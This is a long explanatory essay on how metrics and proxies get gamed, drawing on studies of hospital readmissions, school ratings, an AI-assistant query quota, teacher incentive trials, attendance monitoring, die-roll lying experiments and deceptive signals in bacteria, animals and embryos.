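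Something like this happened nationally. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019) explains that, just after the programme became law, Medicare raised the number of accompanying conditions hospitals could list from 8 to 24. Patients then appeared to be sicker. A team led by the surgeon Andrew Ibrahim attributed 63% of the reported reduction in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*.

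That 63% of the reduction was not necessarily gaming, because a hospital that truthfully filled in the extra spaces on the form was giving Medicare better information than before. But even if every hospital had been honest, comparing adjusted rates across those years would still have been misleading.

Researchers disagree about the rest of the fall. Advisory Board (2019), a health care consultancy, quotes a researcher from a second study of the coding change, who thought the programme most likely "didn't work". He pointed out that readmissions had also fallen at critical access hospitals, small and mostly rural hospitals that the penalties do not cover. But MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that raw readmission rates, which extra coding can't change, fell faster for the penalised conditions than for others. Adjusted rates also continued to fall after 2014,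 though MedPAC notes that hospitals may have continued to code more completely as other payments came to depend on it.

In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that had stronger and weaker incentives under Medicare's rules. He estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the observed fall in readmissions. He considered two responses, better treatment and a change in which patients hospitals admitted, and attributed about half of the reduction to better treatment. A hospital can avoid readmissions without improving treatment by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them under "observation", which does not count as admission.

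Ibrahim's 63% and Gupta's two-thirds add up to more than the whole fall. They can't be combined into a single breakdown because the two studies used different comparisons and Ibrahim's figure concerns the adjusted rate. The penalties probably had some real effect, but a much smaller one than the official figures showed.

The dispute about deaths is more serious. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. The share of heart-failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital rose by about half a percentage point between 2007–10 and 2010–12, and by about as much again by 2012–15. It had been rising before the programme too, but more slowly. Deaths after pneumonia also increased, while deaths after heart attacks did not change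 significantly. The rise was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed to come back.

Wadhera and colleagues could not establish that the programme had caused these deaths, and one of their own results counts against it. When they counted deaths within 45 days of admission rather than after discharge, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions, MDedge reports. A count of deaths after discharge leaves out patients who die in hospital, so it would rise if hospitals began to send dying patients home or to a hospice a few days earlier, even if no more people died overall. Most of those patients would also die without being readmitted.

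*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that the programme had raised deaths either in hospital or afterwards. Gupta found that deaths from heart attacks fell in response to the penalty. The evidence that the penalties killed patients is therefore weak, though an average could hide harm to the few who were wrongly turned away.

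### Texas schools and their pupils' later earnings

In the 1990s Texas rated its high schools Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. The rating depended mainly on the share of pupils who passed state exams in the tenth grade, at about age 16. If a school had enough Black, Hispanic, white or poor pupils, each of those groups also had to reach the required pass rate. The state raised the requirements over the decade.

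David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed these pupils into adulthood in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). Former pupils' degrees and wages at 25 did not affect a school's rating, so the school had no reason to manipulate them. The researchers compared successive year groups at the same school. A school could be safe one year and in danger the next because the standard had risen or because a weaker group of pupils had arrived. The researchers predicted this danger from pupils' eighth-grade scores, from before they reached high school.

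When a school was at risk of being rated Low-Performing, its pupils did better in the exams. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned about 1% more at age 25. Low-scoring pupils at these schools also took more maths courses. Drilling for one exam would probably not have produced such lasting gains on its own.

When a school instead had a chance of being rated Recognized, its pupils gained nothing on average. Those who had arrived with low scores were less likely to finish college and earned less at 25. These schools seem to have classified more of their low-scoring pupils as needing special education, which kept those pupils' exam results out of the rating.

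The state and the exams were the same in both situations, so the choice of metric alone can't explain the difference. A possible reason is that weaker schools would have had to exempt many more pupils to reach their threshold. If 78 of a school's 100 pupils pass and the threshold for Recognized is 80%, the school can reach it by exempting three pupils who would fail, because 78 out of 97 is just over 80%. A school where 35 of 100 pass, and which needs 40% to avoid the lowest rating, would have to exempt 13. That many new special education cases in one year would be hard to explain, and the school could reach the same rating by getting five more pupils to pass.

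Earnings at 25 reflect only the start of a career, and the Texas records omit people who left the state. Neither problem would obviously produce opposite results for the two kinds of pressure.

### A quota for using an AI assistant

Press reports on the leaderboards at Meta and Amazon could not separate useful AI use from waste. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could do this for a large medical-device company in China, because they had the text and time of every query its staff sent to an AI assistant. They also had monthly sales figures for more than 500 individual salespeople.

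The company built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and its own documents, and opened it to about 5,000 staff outside production in March 2025. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to put together a profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. But only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month. At the end of March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who fell short once got a formal warning, and those who did so repeatedly got a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

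By the end of June, 59% of staff had used the assistant at least once. The quota probably caused much of that increase, but the other 41% had never sent a query, despite the fines. In months when employees used the assistant, they sent exactly 200 queries 12% of the time and no more than 220 queries 95% of the time. They also sent more queries late in the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few workdays for 7–8%.

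Gong and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each query was related to the employee's work, and its judgements agreed closely with those of three people on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were personal, off-task or exact repeats of something the same employee had already asked that month. In one off-task query, an employee asked whether cooking deep-sea fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3. The true share of padding was probably higher, because the count would have missed reworded repeats and pointless new questions about work.

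In July headquarters cut the quota from 200 queries to 100 because branches had complained that 200 took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at the queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, so some branches treated the new number as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 never did. The assistant showed employees their own running total but not the target, and many in branches that had not switched kept sending about 200 queries.

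This confusion created the natural experiment. Gong and colleagues compared the change at branches that had switched with the change over the same months at branches that had not. The table gives the estimated effect of the lower quota per employee per month, with 95% confidence intervals. The estimates include employees who sent no queries.

| Outcome | Effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
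|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Monthly sales per salesperson | +7% | +1% to +15% |

Total use fell by 30% of its average level, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Queries about a concrete task in the employee's own job rose by 11.5 a month. Staff still aimed for the quota, and 11% of active users now sent exactly 100 queries. But a quarter of active users went past 110, whereas only 5% had gone past 220 under the old quota.

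The sales finding is the most striking and the least secure. Gong and colleagues have sales figures from only eight branches, though the estimate stays close to 7% when they leave out any one of them. The company did not assign the lower quota at random. Before the change, the branches that switched looked similar to those that did not, and their sales moved in parallel. But branches whose personnel offices acted promptly on the memo may also have been improving in other ways.

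The size of the increase is also hard to explain. Salespeople dropped about 28 repeated or off-task queries a month. In the same data, each such query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so dropping them would account for an increase of only 0.7%. If each query took two minutes, a salesperson would have saved less than an hour a month. Perhaps the end-of-month rush had disrupted the days when deals usually close. Gong and colleagues say they can't separate the possible causes, and the true effect may be nearer to the bottom of their range. Even a small increase would show that the extra queries were worthless to the company, at least among its salespeople.

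The study can't show whether the company would have done better with no quota, because the 200-query rule began everywhere at once and left no group to compare against. Many employees might never have tried the assistant without the rule. The study also doesn't cover output in research or technical support, where the company had no individual figures. Salespeople can manipulate sales figures too, as Larkin found at the software company, but the AI quota gave them no new reason to do so, so sales are a reasonable check on the query counts.

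### When a higher score helped

Bunching was a poor guide to harm. Emergency patients' departure times bunched at four hours and AI users' query counts bunched at 200, but the patients really had left the department sooner, while many of the queries were filler. The harm depended on what people had to do to move the number. Seeing a patient faster is part of treating him well, and getting a pupil through a maths exam usually requires teaching her some maths, but users can raise a query count by typing questions nobody needs answered.

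A readmission rate falls between these. Hospitals can lower it by preparing patients better for going home, by refusing to take them back, or by describing them as sicker. The studies found signs of all three, though perhaps not of refusals that did serious harm. Researchers took most of a decade to begin separating the three.

The room for honest improvement also seems to matter. English hospitals could help many patients leave an hour earlier, and the weakest Texas schools had plenty of pupils who could pass with better teaching. Few employees at the medical-device company seem to have had 200 useful questions a month for an AI assistant. Similarly, the veterans' hospitals with too few doctors could not honestly meet a 14-day target, and their clerks changed the dates. The fine for missing the AI quota stayed the same when the quota fell, so the improvement there came from the lower quota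 and does not test the prediction that higher stakes widen the gap.

This explanation fits the cases after the fact, and there are only a handful of them, from places that happened to keep good records of the real outcome. But it does predict that padding should begin at about the level where an agent runs out of honest ways to raise the score, and a manager could check that in advance.

A separate measure of the goal can also miss harm caused by meeting a target. The eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital would have looked like a success in a study of waiting times and deaths.

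## Randomised trials and laboratory experiments

The medical-device company's branches chose whether to adopt the lower AI quota. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who comes under a metric, so schools that were about to improve are no more likely to be chosen than others. If the rewarded schools later do better than the rest, the cause is either the reward or luck, and researchers can calculate how often luck alone would produce so large a difference. They can also plan a separate measure of the goal from the start, such as a test that carries no reward. A trial can therefore estimate both how much a metric helped and how much of the rise in scores reflected no real improvement.

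### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, drew 50 primary schools at random from 100 struggling ones in western Kenya and offered their teachers prizes for good results in the district exams. Each teacher at a winning school got a suit, a set of crockery, a tea set or some bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's pay. Twenty-four of the 50 schools won prizes.

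The charity didn't want schools to raise their averages by losing weak pupils, so it counted everyone enrolled at the start. It gave pupils who missed an exam 15 marks out of 100, which was less than they could expect from guessing. In English, which included an essay, it gave them zero.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports its results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. On the formula that decided the prizes, the 50 schools scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the others in the first year and 0.22 higher in the second.

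About two-thirds of the second-year gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Pupils who sat it averaged 38 marks, and the formula gave absent pupils an average of about 13 across all subjects, so each extra candidate added about 25 marks to a school's total. Turnout rose by seven percentage points, enough to raise the average by about 1.8 marks even if nobody had learned anything. Candidates also scored about 1.7 marks more than they otherwise would have, but only 59% of pupils sat the exam, so this added 1 mark to the average.

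The extra exam turnout was arguably not gaming, since the charity had deliberately rewarded it. But the charity had hoped to keep children in school, and the dropout rate didn't change. Persuading an enrolled pupil to sit the exam, and the family to pay the fee of about $2, was presumably easier than stopping another pupil from leaving school.

The charity also set tests that had no effect on the prizes. In the second year, pupils at the prize schools were ahead by about 0.14 on the district exams but scored about the same as other pupils on the charity's tests. The district exams were almost all multiple choice, while the charity's tests that year mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. Pupils at the prize schools did better on the few harder multiple-choice questions in the charity's English test, as you would expect if their teachers had told them to answer every question.

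Head teachers at the prize schools reported more exam preparation sessions, but their staff came to work no more often than teachers elsewhere. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more of it than pupils at other schools. When the prizes ended, the prize schools no longer scored higher than the other schools on the formula.

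Glewwe and colleagues concluded that the prizes had done little for broader learning, but they could not rule out a moderate gain, even one of 0.1 on the charity's tests. They also found no sign that other learning had suffered, as it can in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, so they may have had enough slack to add exam practice without cutting other teaching.

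### Bonuses for teachers in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial, which began in 2005 in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress in maths and language. In another 100, all teachers could earn the same bonus for the whole school's progress, and the last 100 offered no bonus. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point rise in average scores, beyond a 5% threshold in the first year. The researchers set the rate so that bonuses would average about 3% of annual pay.

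After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards their teachers' bonuses. The gains were about as large on new questions as on repeated ones, and about as large on questions that presented familiar material in an unfamiliar way as on textbook exercises.

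The gains in science and social studies seem to have come through reading and arithmetic. Pupils who improved, especially in language, tended to do better in the other subjects, and once Muralidharan and Sundararaman adjusted for this, the bonus schools had almost no further advantage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also allows for cases like this, where rewarding one task helps another.

The trial also gave 100 schools an extra teacher and another 100 a grant for materials. Pupils in these schools gained about 0.09 after two years, compared with 0.22 in the bonus schools, even though the bonuses cost about a quarter less. Few studies of metrics compare an incentive with other uses of the money, though this is much more useful to a government than comparing it with doing nothing.

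Indian teachers responded in some of the same ways as Kenyan ones. They were absent as often as before, about a quarter of the time, and visiting observers saw no change in their lessons. But 30% of teachers in the bonus schools said they had given practice tests, compared with 14% in other schools, and 16% had taught extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5%. Such practice seems to have taught Kenyan pupils mainly how to take the exam, whereas Indian pupils apparently learned the subject.

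The size of the reward may explain part of the difference. The Indian bonus, 3% of annual pay, was about a third of a month's pay. The Kenyan prizes were similar in size, but about half the schools won nothing, so the average across all 50 was about 15% of a month's pay. Kenyan schools also had to beat other schools to win, while Indian teachers above the threshold earned more for every extra point. Paying teachers for results doesn't reliably work, though. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay did not affect learning.

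The Indian scheme also left teachers fewer easy ways to earn the bonus. Outside teams of five ran the tests in each school, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers at a supervised central location. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and the bonus schools lost pupils at the same rate as the others. In Kenya, many pupils normally missed the exam, so teachers could raise scores a lot just by getting more pupils to take it.

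Glewwe and colleagues knew of the Indian results, but thought it difficult to tell whether the difference in results came from the countries, the schemes or the ways of measuring learning. Each trial used a lottery to compare schools within one country, but the schemes were not assigned to countries at random, so comparing the two trials is no stronger than any other comparison of two places.

### Cameras for teachers, time stamps for nurses

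Both trials in the second pair took place in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, with the Indian charity Seva Mandir. Both used a machine to record whether people came to work.

Seva Mandir ran small informal schools in villages, and their teachers were often absent. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a trial in 113 of these schools. In about half of them, a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time. Seva Mandir used the photographs to calculate the teacher's pay.

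Duflo and Hanna measured absence through unannounced visits to both groups of schools, not from the photographs. In *Monitoring Works* (2005), they report that teachers were absent 42% of the time in schools without cameras and 22% in schools with them. When the schools were open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as the others, although they could have posed for two photographs and ignored the class in between. After a year, their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than those of pupils in the other schools. The final version of the study, *Incentives Work* (2012), by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, puts the fall in absence at 21 percentage points and finds that teachers responded strongly to the money.

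Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses, as Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) describe in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*. The nurses worked in small rural health centres that were shut more than half the time. Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 of the 72 centres with one nurse in the trial. It monitored the more recently hired nurse three days a week at 16 of the 28 centres with two nurses. Each monitored nurse had to stamp and sign a register on the wall three times a day. The district's chief medical officer announced that nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and that those who did it again would be suspended.

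At first this worked well. Between May and October 2006, unannounced visitors to the one-nurse centres found monitored nurses present on 59% of Mondays, compared with 30% at the other centres. From November to June the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007 monitored nurses were there only about a quarter of the time. The benefit lasted longer at the two-nurse centres, but it had also disappeared by the end.

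The official records showed more "machine problems" and more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly working elsewhere, but no rise in absence. Some of the time-stamping machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall, which nurses had told Seva Mandir they would do. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she met somebody from Seva Mandir at the centre to replace it, so she could avoid monitoring for longer by staying away.

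Only the nurses' supervisors at larger health centres could approve exempt days, and those supervisors also applied the pay deductions. Banerjee and colleagues asked for a list of approved days, but the supervisors would not share it. Verifiable official meetings had not become more frequent. The increase was in exemptions for activities such as surveys and immunisation work, which nobody could verify. The supervisors were either giving nurses excuses or accepting ones the nurses had invented.

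Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials could not openly refuse a scheme that asked nurses to come to work only half the time, but the nurses were pressing them to end it. Generous exemptions satisfied both sides, because everyone was formally following the rules. The machine stopped nurses from controlling their own attendance records, as the theory recommends, but the exemptions let their supervisors decide what counted as an absence.

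J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that incentives quickly fail from within if supervisors have any discretion over them. That is plausible, since Seva Mandir controlled both monitoring and pay in its own schools but only monitoring in the health centres, but one failed scheme is too little evidence for so general a claim. The workers' terms of employment also differed between the two trials. The 2011 version of *Incentives Work* notes that teachers on a charity's yearly contracts are easier to monitor than government staff. But the second nurses in the two-nurse centres were also on yearly contracts, and their attendance collapsed too, so job security can't be the whole explanation.

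Attendance was also a worse proxy for health care than for schooling. Even in the good months, the monitored centres had no more patients than the others. There was usually fewer than one patient there at a time, so a nurse with perfect attendance would have spent much of the day alone. Most people in the area had given up on the public clinics and went to private practitioners or traditional healers instead. Many distrusted the nurses, suspecting that they cared only about sterilising people.

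### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested more cleanly what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job. They offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for the quantity they produced, and hired inspectors to check the quality without telling the workers, who therefore had no reason to act differently for the inspectors. The working paper describes 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations of their output.

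Workers offered the bonus made more goods, but of lower quality. The effect depended on how the factory already paid them. In Hong and colleagues' 2013 version, workers on a flat wage produced a lot more, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Those already paid by the piece produced only slightly more, with no effect on quality. In the published version, too, quality fell by a statistically significant amount only among workers on a flat wage.

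This does not mean that piecework is harmless. Pieceworkers already earned more for working faster, so they may have been sacrificing as much quality as they could before the experiment began, leaving little for a further bonus to change. An employer who compared only pieceworkers with and without the bonus would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that paying for speed doesn't reduce quality. The Chinese bonus also rewarded only quantity, with no rule like Lincoln Electric's on repairing faulty parts.

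### Lying about a die

These trials measured gaming in jobs where people had many ways to respond. Laboratory experiments can isolate one of those ways, falsification. In the most common method, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that amount of money. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5, so the researcher can estimate how much the group is lying.

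*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies and found that people "lie surprisingly little". The data cover more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, according to the website where Abeler and colleagues published them. On average, people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, whereas economists had long assumed that people misreport private information whenever it pays. If people report a private die roll and receive a dollar per point, honest reporting earns $3.50 on average and always reporting a six earns $6, while real participants would get about $4.10.

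Abeler and colleagues tested many explanations for this restraint and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest matters even when nobody can check, because a person who claims the highest number knows it looks suspicious.

The average doesn't show how many of the top scores are false, which matters to anyone who rewards them. Suppose 600 people roll the die, and 150 of them always claim a six while the rest tell the truth. The average report is then about 4.1, close to the real figure. The honest people report 75 sixes and the liars report 150, of which only about 25 are true. More than half of all reported sixes are therefore false, even though three-quarters of the people are honest. Real participants don't divide so neatly into liars and truth-tellers, but an evaluator who promoted everyone with a six would still favour the dishonest,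 much as Frankel and Kartik's model predicts.

Other tasks let people cheat in different ways, for example by misreporting how many puzzles they have solved. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, analysed 565 experiments with four kinds of task because findings about when people cheat had been partly contradictory. One-quarter therefore cannot be assumed to be a natural rate of lying that also holds in offices and hospitals.

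The die-roll results rule out the idea that people will game whatever they can. Even with an opportunity and a financial reward, most people do not lie as much as they could, which helps to explain why Jacob and Levitt found signs of cheating in only a small minority of Chicago classes. But the experiments provide much less evidence about gaming that requires no lie. A Kenyan teacher who drills pupils in multiple-choice technique, or a software saleswoman who offers a discount to close a deal in March, has not lied and can feel honest.

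Laboratory participants also act alone, for a few minutes and for a small sum. Nobody's job depends on the die, and no supervisor approves false reports, whereas the supervisors in Udaipur seem to have done so. Surrogation can't occur either, because the number on a die doesn't stand for any goal.

### Gaming takes time to learn

Most of these experiments were short, and the longer ones suggest that an experiment's length affects its results. The Kenyan prizes had a larger effect on both scores and preparation sessions in the second year than in the first. Some teachers had not fully realised until the first prize ceremony that pupils who missed the exam counted against them. If Banerjee and colleagues had stopped in October 2006, they would have reported that monitoring nearly doubled the nurses' attendance.

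A short trial can also make a metric look worse than it is. Glewwe and colleagues point out that a permanent scheme might have given Kenyan teachers more reason to invest in lasting learning, because the benefits would have counted towards later prizes. Over a decade, performance pay might also attract different people to teaching, which a two-year trial cannot measure.

Researchers also tend to protect their metrics better than an ordinary administration would. The Indian trial spent about 5,000 rupees per school each year on outside testing and marking, half as much as it spent on the individual bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expect teachers to become more sophisticated about the formula if a government adopts such a scheme permanently. The government would also have to keep paying the outside examiners, and the easiest way to save money would be to let schools test their own pupils.

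## Misleading proxies in bacteria, plants and animals

Other organisms also rely on proxies. A bacterium cannot detect in advance where it will grow fastest, so it follows traces of certain chemicals, and a peahen cannot inspect a peacock's genes, so she looks at his tail. The claim that simpler organisms suffer less distortion than people do covers two very different situations. A beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle is misled by its own proxy, but nobody is exploiting it. A male spider that wraps something worthless in silk and presents it to a female gains a mating at her expense, which is much more like a clerk logging calls that never took place.

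### Chemicals that bacteria cannot use

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims in short, fairly straight runs and tumbles into a new direction between them. Receptors on its surface detect certain chemicals. When the concentration of one that attracts it is rising, the bacterium runs for longer before it tumbles, so over time it drifts towards the source. In *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021) estimate that building and powering the swimming machinery takes up to several per cent of the cell's protein and energy. Swimming towards something useless therefore wastes resources.

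In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that *E. coli* responds to the presence of a chemical rather than to its value as food. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) summarises his results. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not digest, but not towards some they digested readily. Certain mutants ignored a chemical they could still use. Chemicals with similar structures competed with each other as attractants, as you would expect if a receptor responds to a molecule's shape.

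Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, uses a proxy closer to the goal, because its movement depends on how well it is digesting what it finds. It does not approach indigestible imitations of its food. If researchers block its digestion of one attractant, it stops approaching that chemical but still approaches others. Both species are single-celled, so simplicity alone doesn't determine how easily a proxy misleads an organism. The contrast may be less sharp than Adler thought. He listed glycerol as a food that does not attract *E. coli*, but Egbert and colleagues mention a later experiment in which it did.

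The receptors seem to work well in ordinary surroundings. Colin and colleagues report that, among chemicals of the same type, bacteria tend to be most attracted to the ones they prefer to consume. Some apparent exceptions may not be failures. *Bacillus subtilis* seems to follow amino acids because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter, where it can feed on other things, so a biologist who assumed that its goal was an immediate meal would wrongly count this as a mistake.

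### Gulls, beetles and rats

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at their parent's bill, which has a red spot near the tip. The Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated substitute a supernormal stimulus. The chicks' response resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, because their preference evolved in response to real bills, and no real bill looked like the rod.

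In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of a large brown beetle species in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass and small bumps resembled a female's wing cases. One male stayed on his bottle while ants attacked him.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on a brief current by pressing a lever. One pressed it about 7,500 times in 12 hours. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy later gave rats only an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some chose so much stimulation that they began to starve.

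John and colleagues describe a similar process in drug addiction. The chemical dopamine helps the brain estimate which actions are worth repeating, and many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, whether or not taking them does the animal any good. The brain then strengthens the habit of taking the drug. This is proxy failure in the full sense, because rewarding actions by the dopamine signal causes the gap between signal and benefit. The beetles' case differs because people left a new object where the old proxy had worked, and the beetles' preference did not make the bottles shinier.

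Experimenters supplied the rods, electrodes and indigestible chemicals, so none of these cases shows how often animals are misled in the wild. But they do show that people aren't the only organisms that are easy to mislead. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar because of how it binds to a tongue receptor that evolved to detect nutritious food. The main difference from Adler's bacteria is that people often choose aspartame because it adds almost no calories.

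### A hormone that imitates the mother's own

The best-described case of one organism exploiting another's proxy happens unconsciously during pregnancy. McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, cite estimates that between 22% and more than 70% of human embryos die in the first month. They argue that much of this is selection by the mother's body, which ends unpromising pregnancies early to save resources for later ones. But an embryo usually does better by surviving, even if its mother would have more healthy children without it.

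In its first weeks, a pregnancy depends on the corpus luteum, a structure that forms in the ovary where the egg was released. The corpus luteum needs luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland to make progesterone, the hormone that keeps the lining of the womb in place. If progesterone falls, the lining breaks down and the embryo is lost, often in what looks like an ordinary or slightly late period.

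Embryos of monkeys, apes and humans produce their own version of LH, called chorionic gonadotropin (CG), and horses evolved one independently. CG enters the mother's blood and keeps the corpus luteum working even if her own LH declines. McCoy and Haig suggest that this began as a simple form of cheating, and compare it to a student forging an A+ on a report card.

Mothers' bodies then evolved in response. In species whose embryos make CG, the amount of hormone needed to maintain the corpus luteum rises steeply after ovulation, which does not happen in other mammals. McCoy and Haig think this turned the forged signal into a useful test, because CG is a protein with sugars attached, and making plenty of it shows that some of the embryo's basic chemistry works.

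But an embryo can also raise its CG level without being any healthier. When production is steady, the amount of a hormone in the blood is proportional to the production rate multiplied by the half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. Evolution changed both. A single set of human chromosomes carries six copies of the gene for the distinctive part of CG, and a rhesus macaque's carries three. LH has a half-life of 21–25 minutes, while estimates for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. Even at 11 hours, the same production rate would sustain nearly 30 times as much CG as LH. CG lasts longer partly because it has an extra segment at the end of the molecule. Without that segment, its half-life falls to about a third, according to *Research Progress on the Impact of Human Chorionic Gonadotropin on Reproductive Performance*. Horse CG has a similar segment.

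Suppose healthy embryos produce 12 units of CG, weak ones produce 8, and the mother's body requires 10. A weak embryo with a mutation that doubles its output produces 16 and survives. Because carriers survive more often, the mutation spreads until healthy embryos produce 24 units and weak ones 16. Both kinds now pass the test. If mothers then evolve a requirement of 20, the test separates the embryos as well as it did before, but at twice the level of hormone. Many such rounds could have led to the enormous concentrations of CG that embryos produce today, even if the test was never useless for long.

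McCoy and Haig call this race a proxy treadmill. The gene copies and half-lives are measurements, but the order of events and the reasons for them are an interpretation based on living species. *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* presents the maternal test as one view of CG's evolution, compatible with others. McCoy and Haig predict that mothers' receptors should have evolved unusually fast where the hormone binds, and evidence that they didn't could count against this view.

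CG is probably not the only test. *The Role of Decidual Subpopulations in Implantation, Menstruation and Miscarriage* cites studies of healthy young women in which 30% of pregnancies failed after CG had begun to rise. In many early losses, CG levels looked normal until the miscarriage was under way. Mothers' bodies may have evolved further checks as CG became less informative, which the treadmill would predict. But some of these embryos may simply have died of their own defects.

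### Races, pigments and empty gifts

A Virginia opossum can give birth to more young than she can feed. In 1920 Carl Hartman reported seeing 18 newborns reach a pouch where they competed for 13 teats. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, have eight teats and up to 17 young, and in one litter all the young that failed to get a teat had disappeared within 12 hours. John and colleagues treat speed in reaching a teat as the mother's proxy for the quality of her young. They argue that newborns have exceptionally strong forearms because those that put their energy into forearms can beat healthier rivals that developed more evenly.

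Nobody disputes that newborn marsupials race for teats, but there is little evidence that the race is a test they game. In 2020 McCoy and Haig only asked whether they have adaptations for gaming such a test. Kangaroos usually bear one young at a time, yet that newborn also has strong forelimbs, because it has to climb to the pouch. To show gaming, a biologist would need to find that forelimbs are stronger where more newborns compete for each teat, or that the winners are often less healthy than the losers.

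Male guppies have orange spots that females find attractive. The colour comes partly from carotenoids, pigments that fish get from their food, so a bright male has probably fed well. But some males also colour their spots with pteridines, which their bodies make and which may take fewer resources to produce. Females cannot always tell which pigment produces the colour. Pteridines deceive them only if a sickly male can make the pigment as easily as a healthy one, and finding it in a spot does not show whether he can.

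The evidence on nursery web spiders is stronger because researchers have counted how often males deceive females. A male offers a female food wrapped in silk, and she eats it while they mate. McCoy and Haig report that males gave worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials. These males were not in poor condition, and they wrapped worthless gifts in more silk, which hid the contents and kept the female occupied for longer.

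Even plants have conflicts of this kind. In *Syzygium cuminii*, a tree that discards many of its embryos, an embryo can secrete substances that cause the tree to abort the others. But plants can also select embryos well. *Banksia spinulosa*, an Australian shrub, aborts self-fertilised embryos, which are of lower quality than those with two parents.

### What keeps a signal reliable

Biologists call a signal honest if it reliably indicates quality, whatever the animal intends. Some signals are hard to fake because quality directly causes them. For example, dwarf mongooses mark objects with scent, and a larger animal can reach higher. The link is imperfect, because undersized males mark higher than their size would suggest. Dwarf mongooses typically do handstands to leave their marks, but once every male does this, the height of the mark again indicates his size.

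A signal may also be reliable because it burdens the signaller. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is informative because it is a handicap that only a fit male can bear. Suppose a long tail adds 10 units of reproductive success through extra matings, but growing it takes away 6 from a healthy male and 14 from a sickly one. Only the healthy male gains by growing one, so peahens can trust it. If it took away 6 from both, both would grow long tails and peahens could not use them to tell the males apart. The handicap therefore makes the signal reliable only if it is greater for low-quality males.

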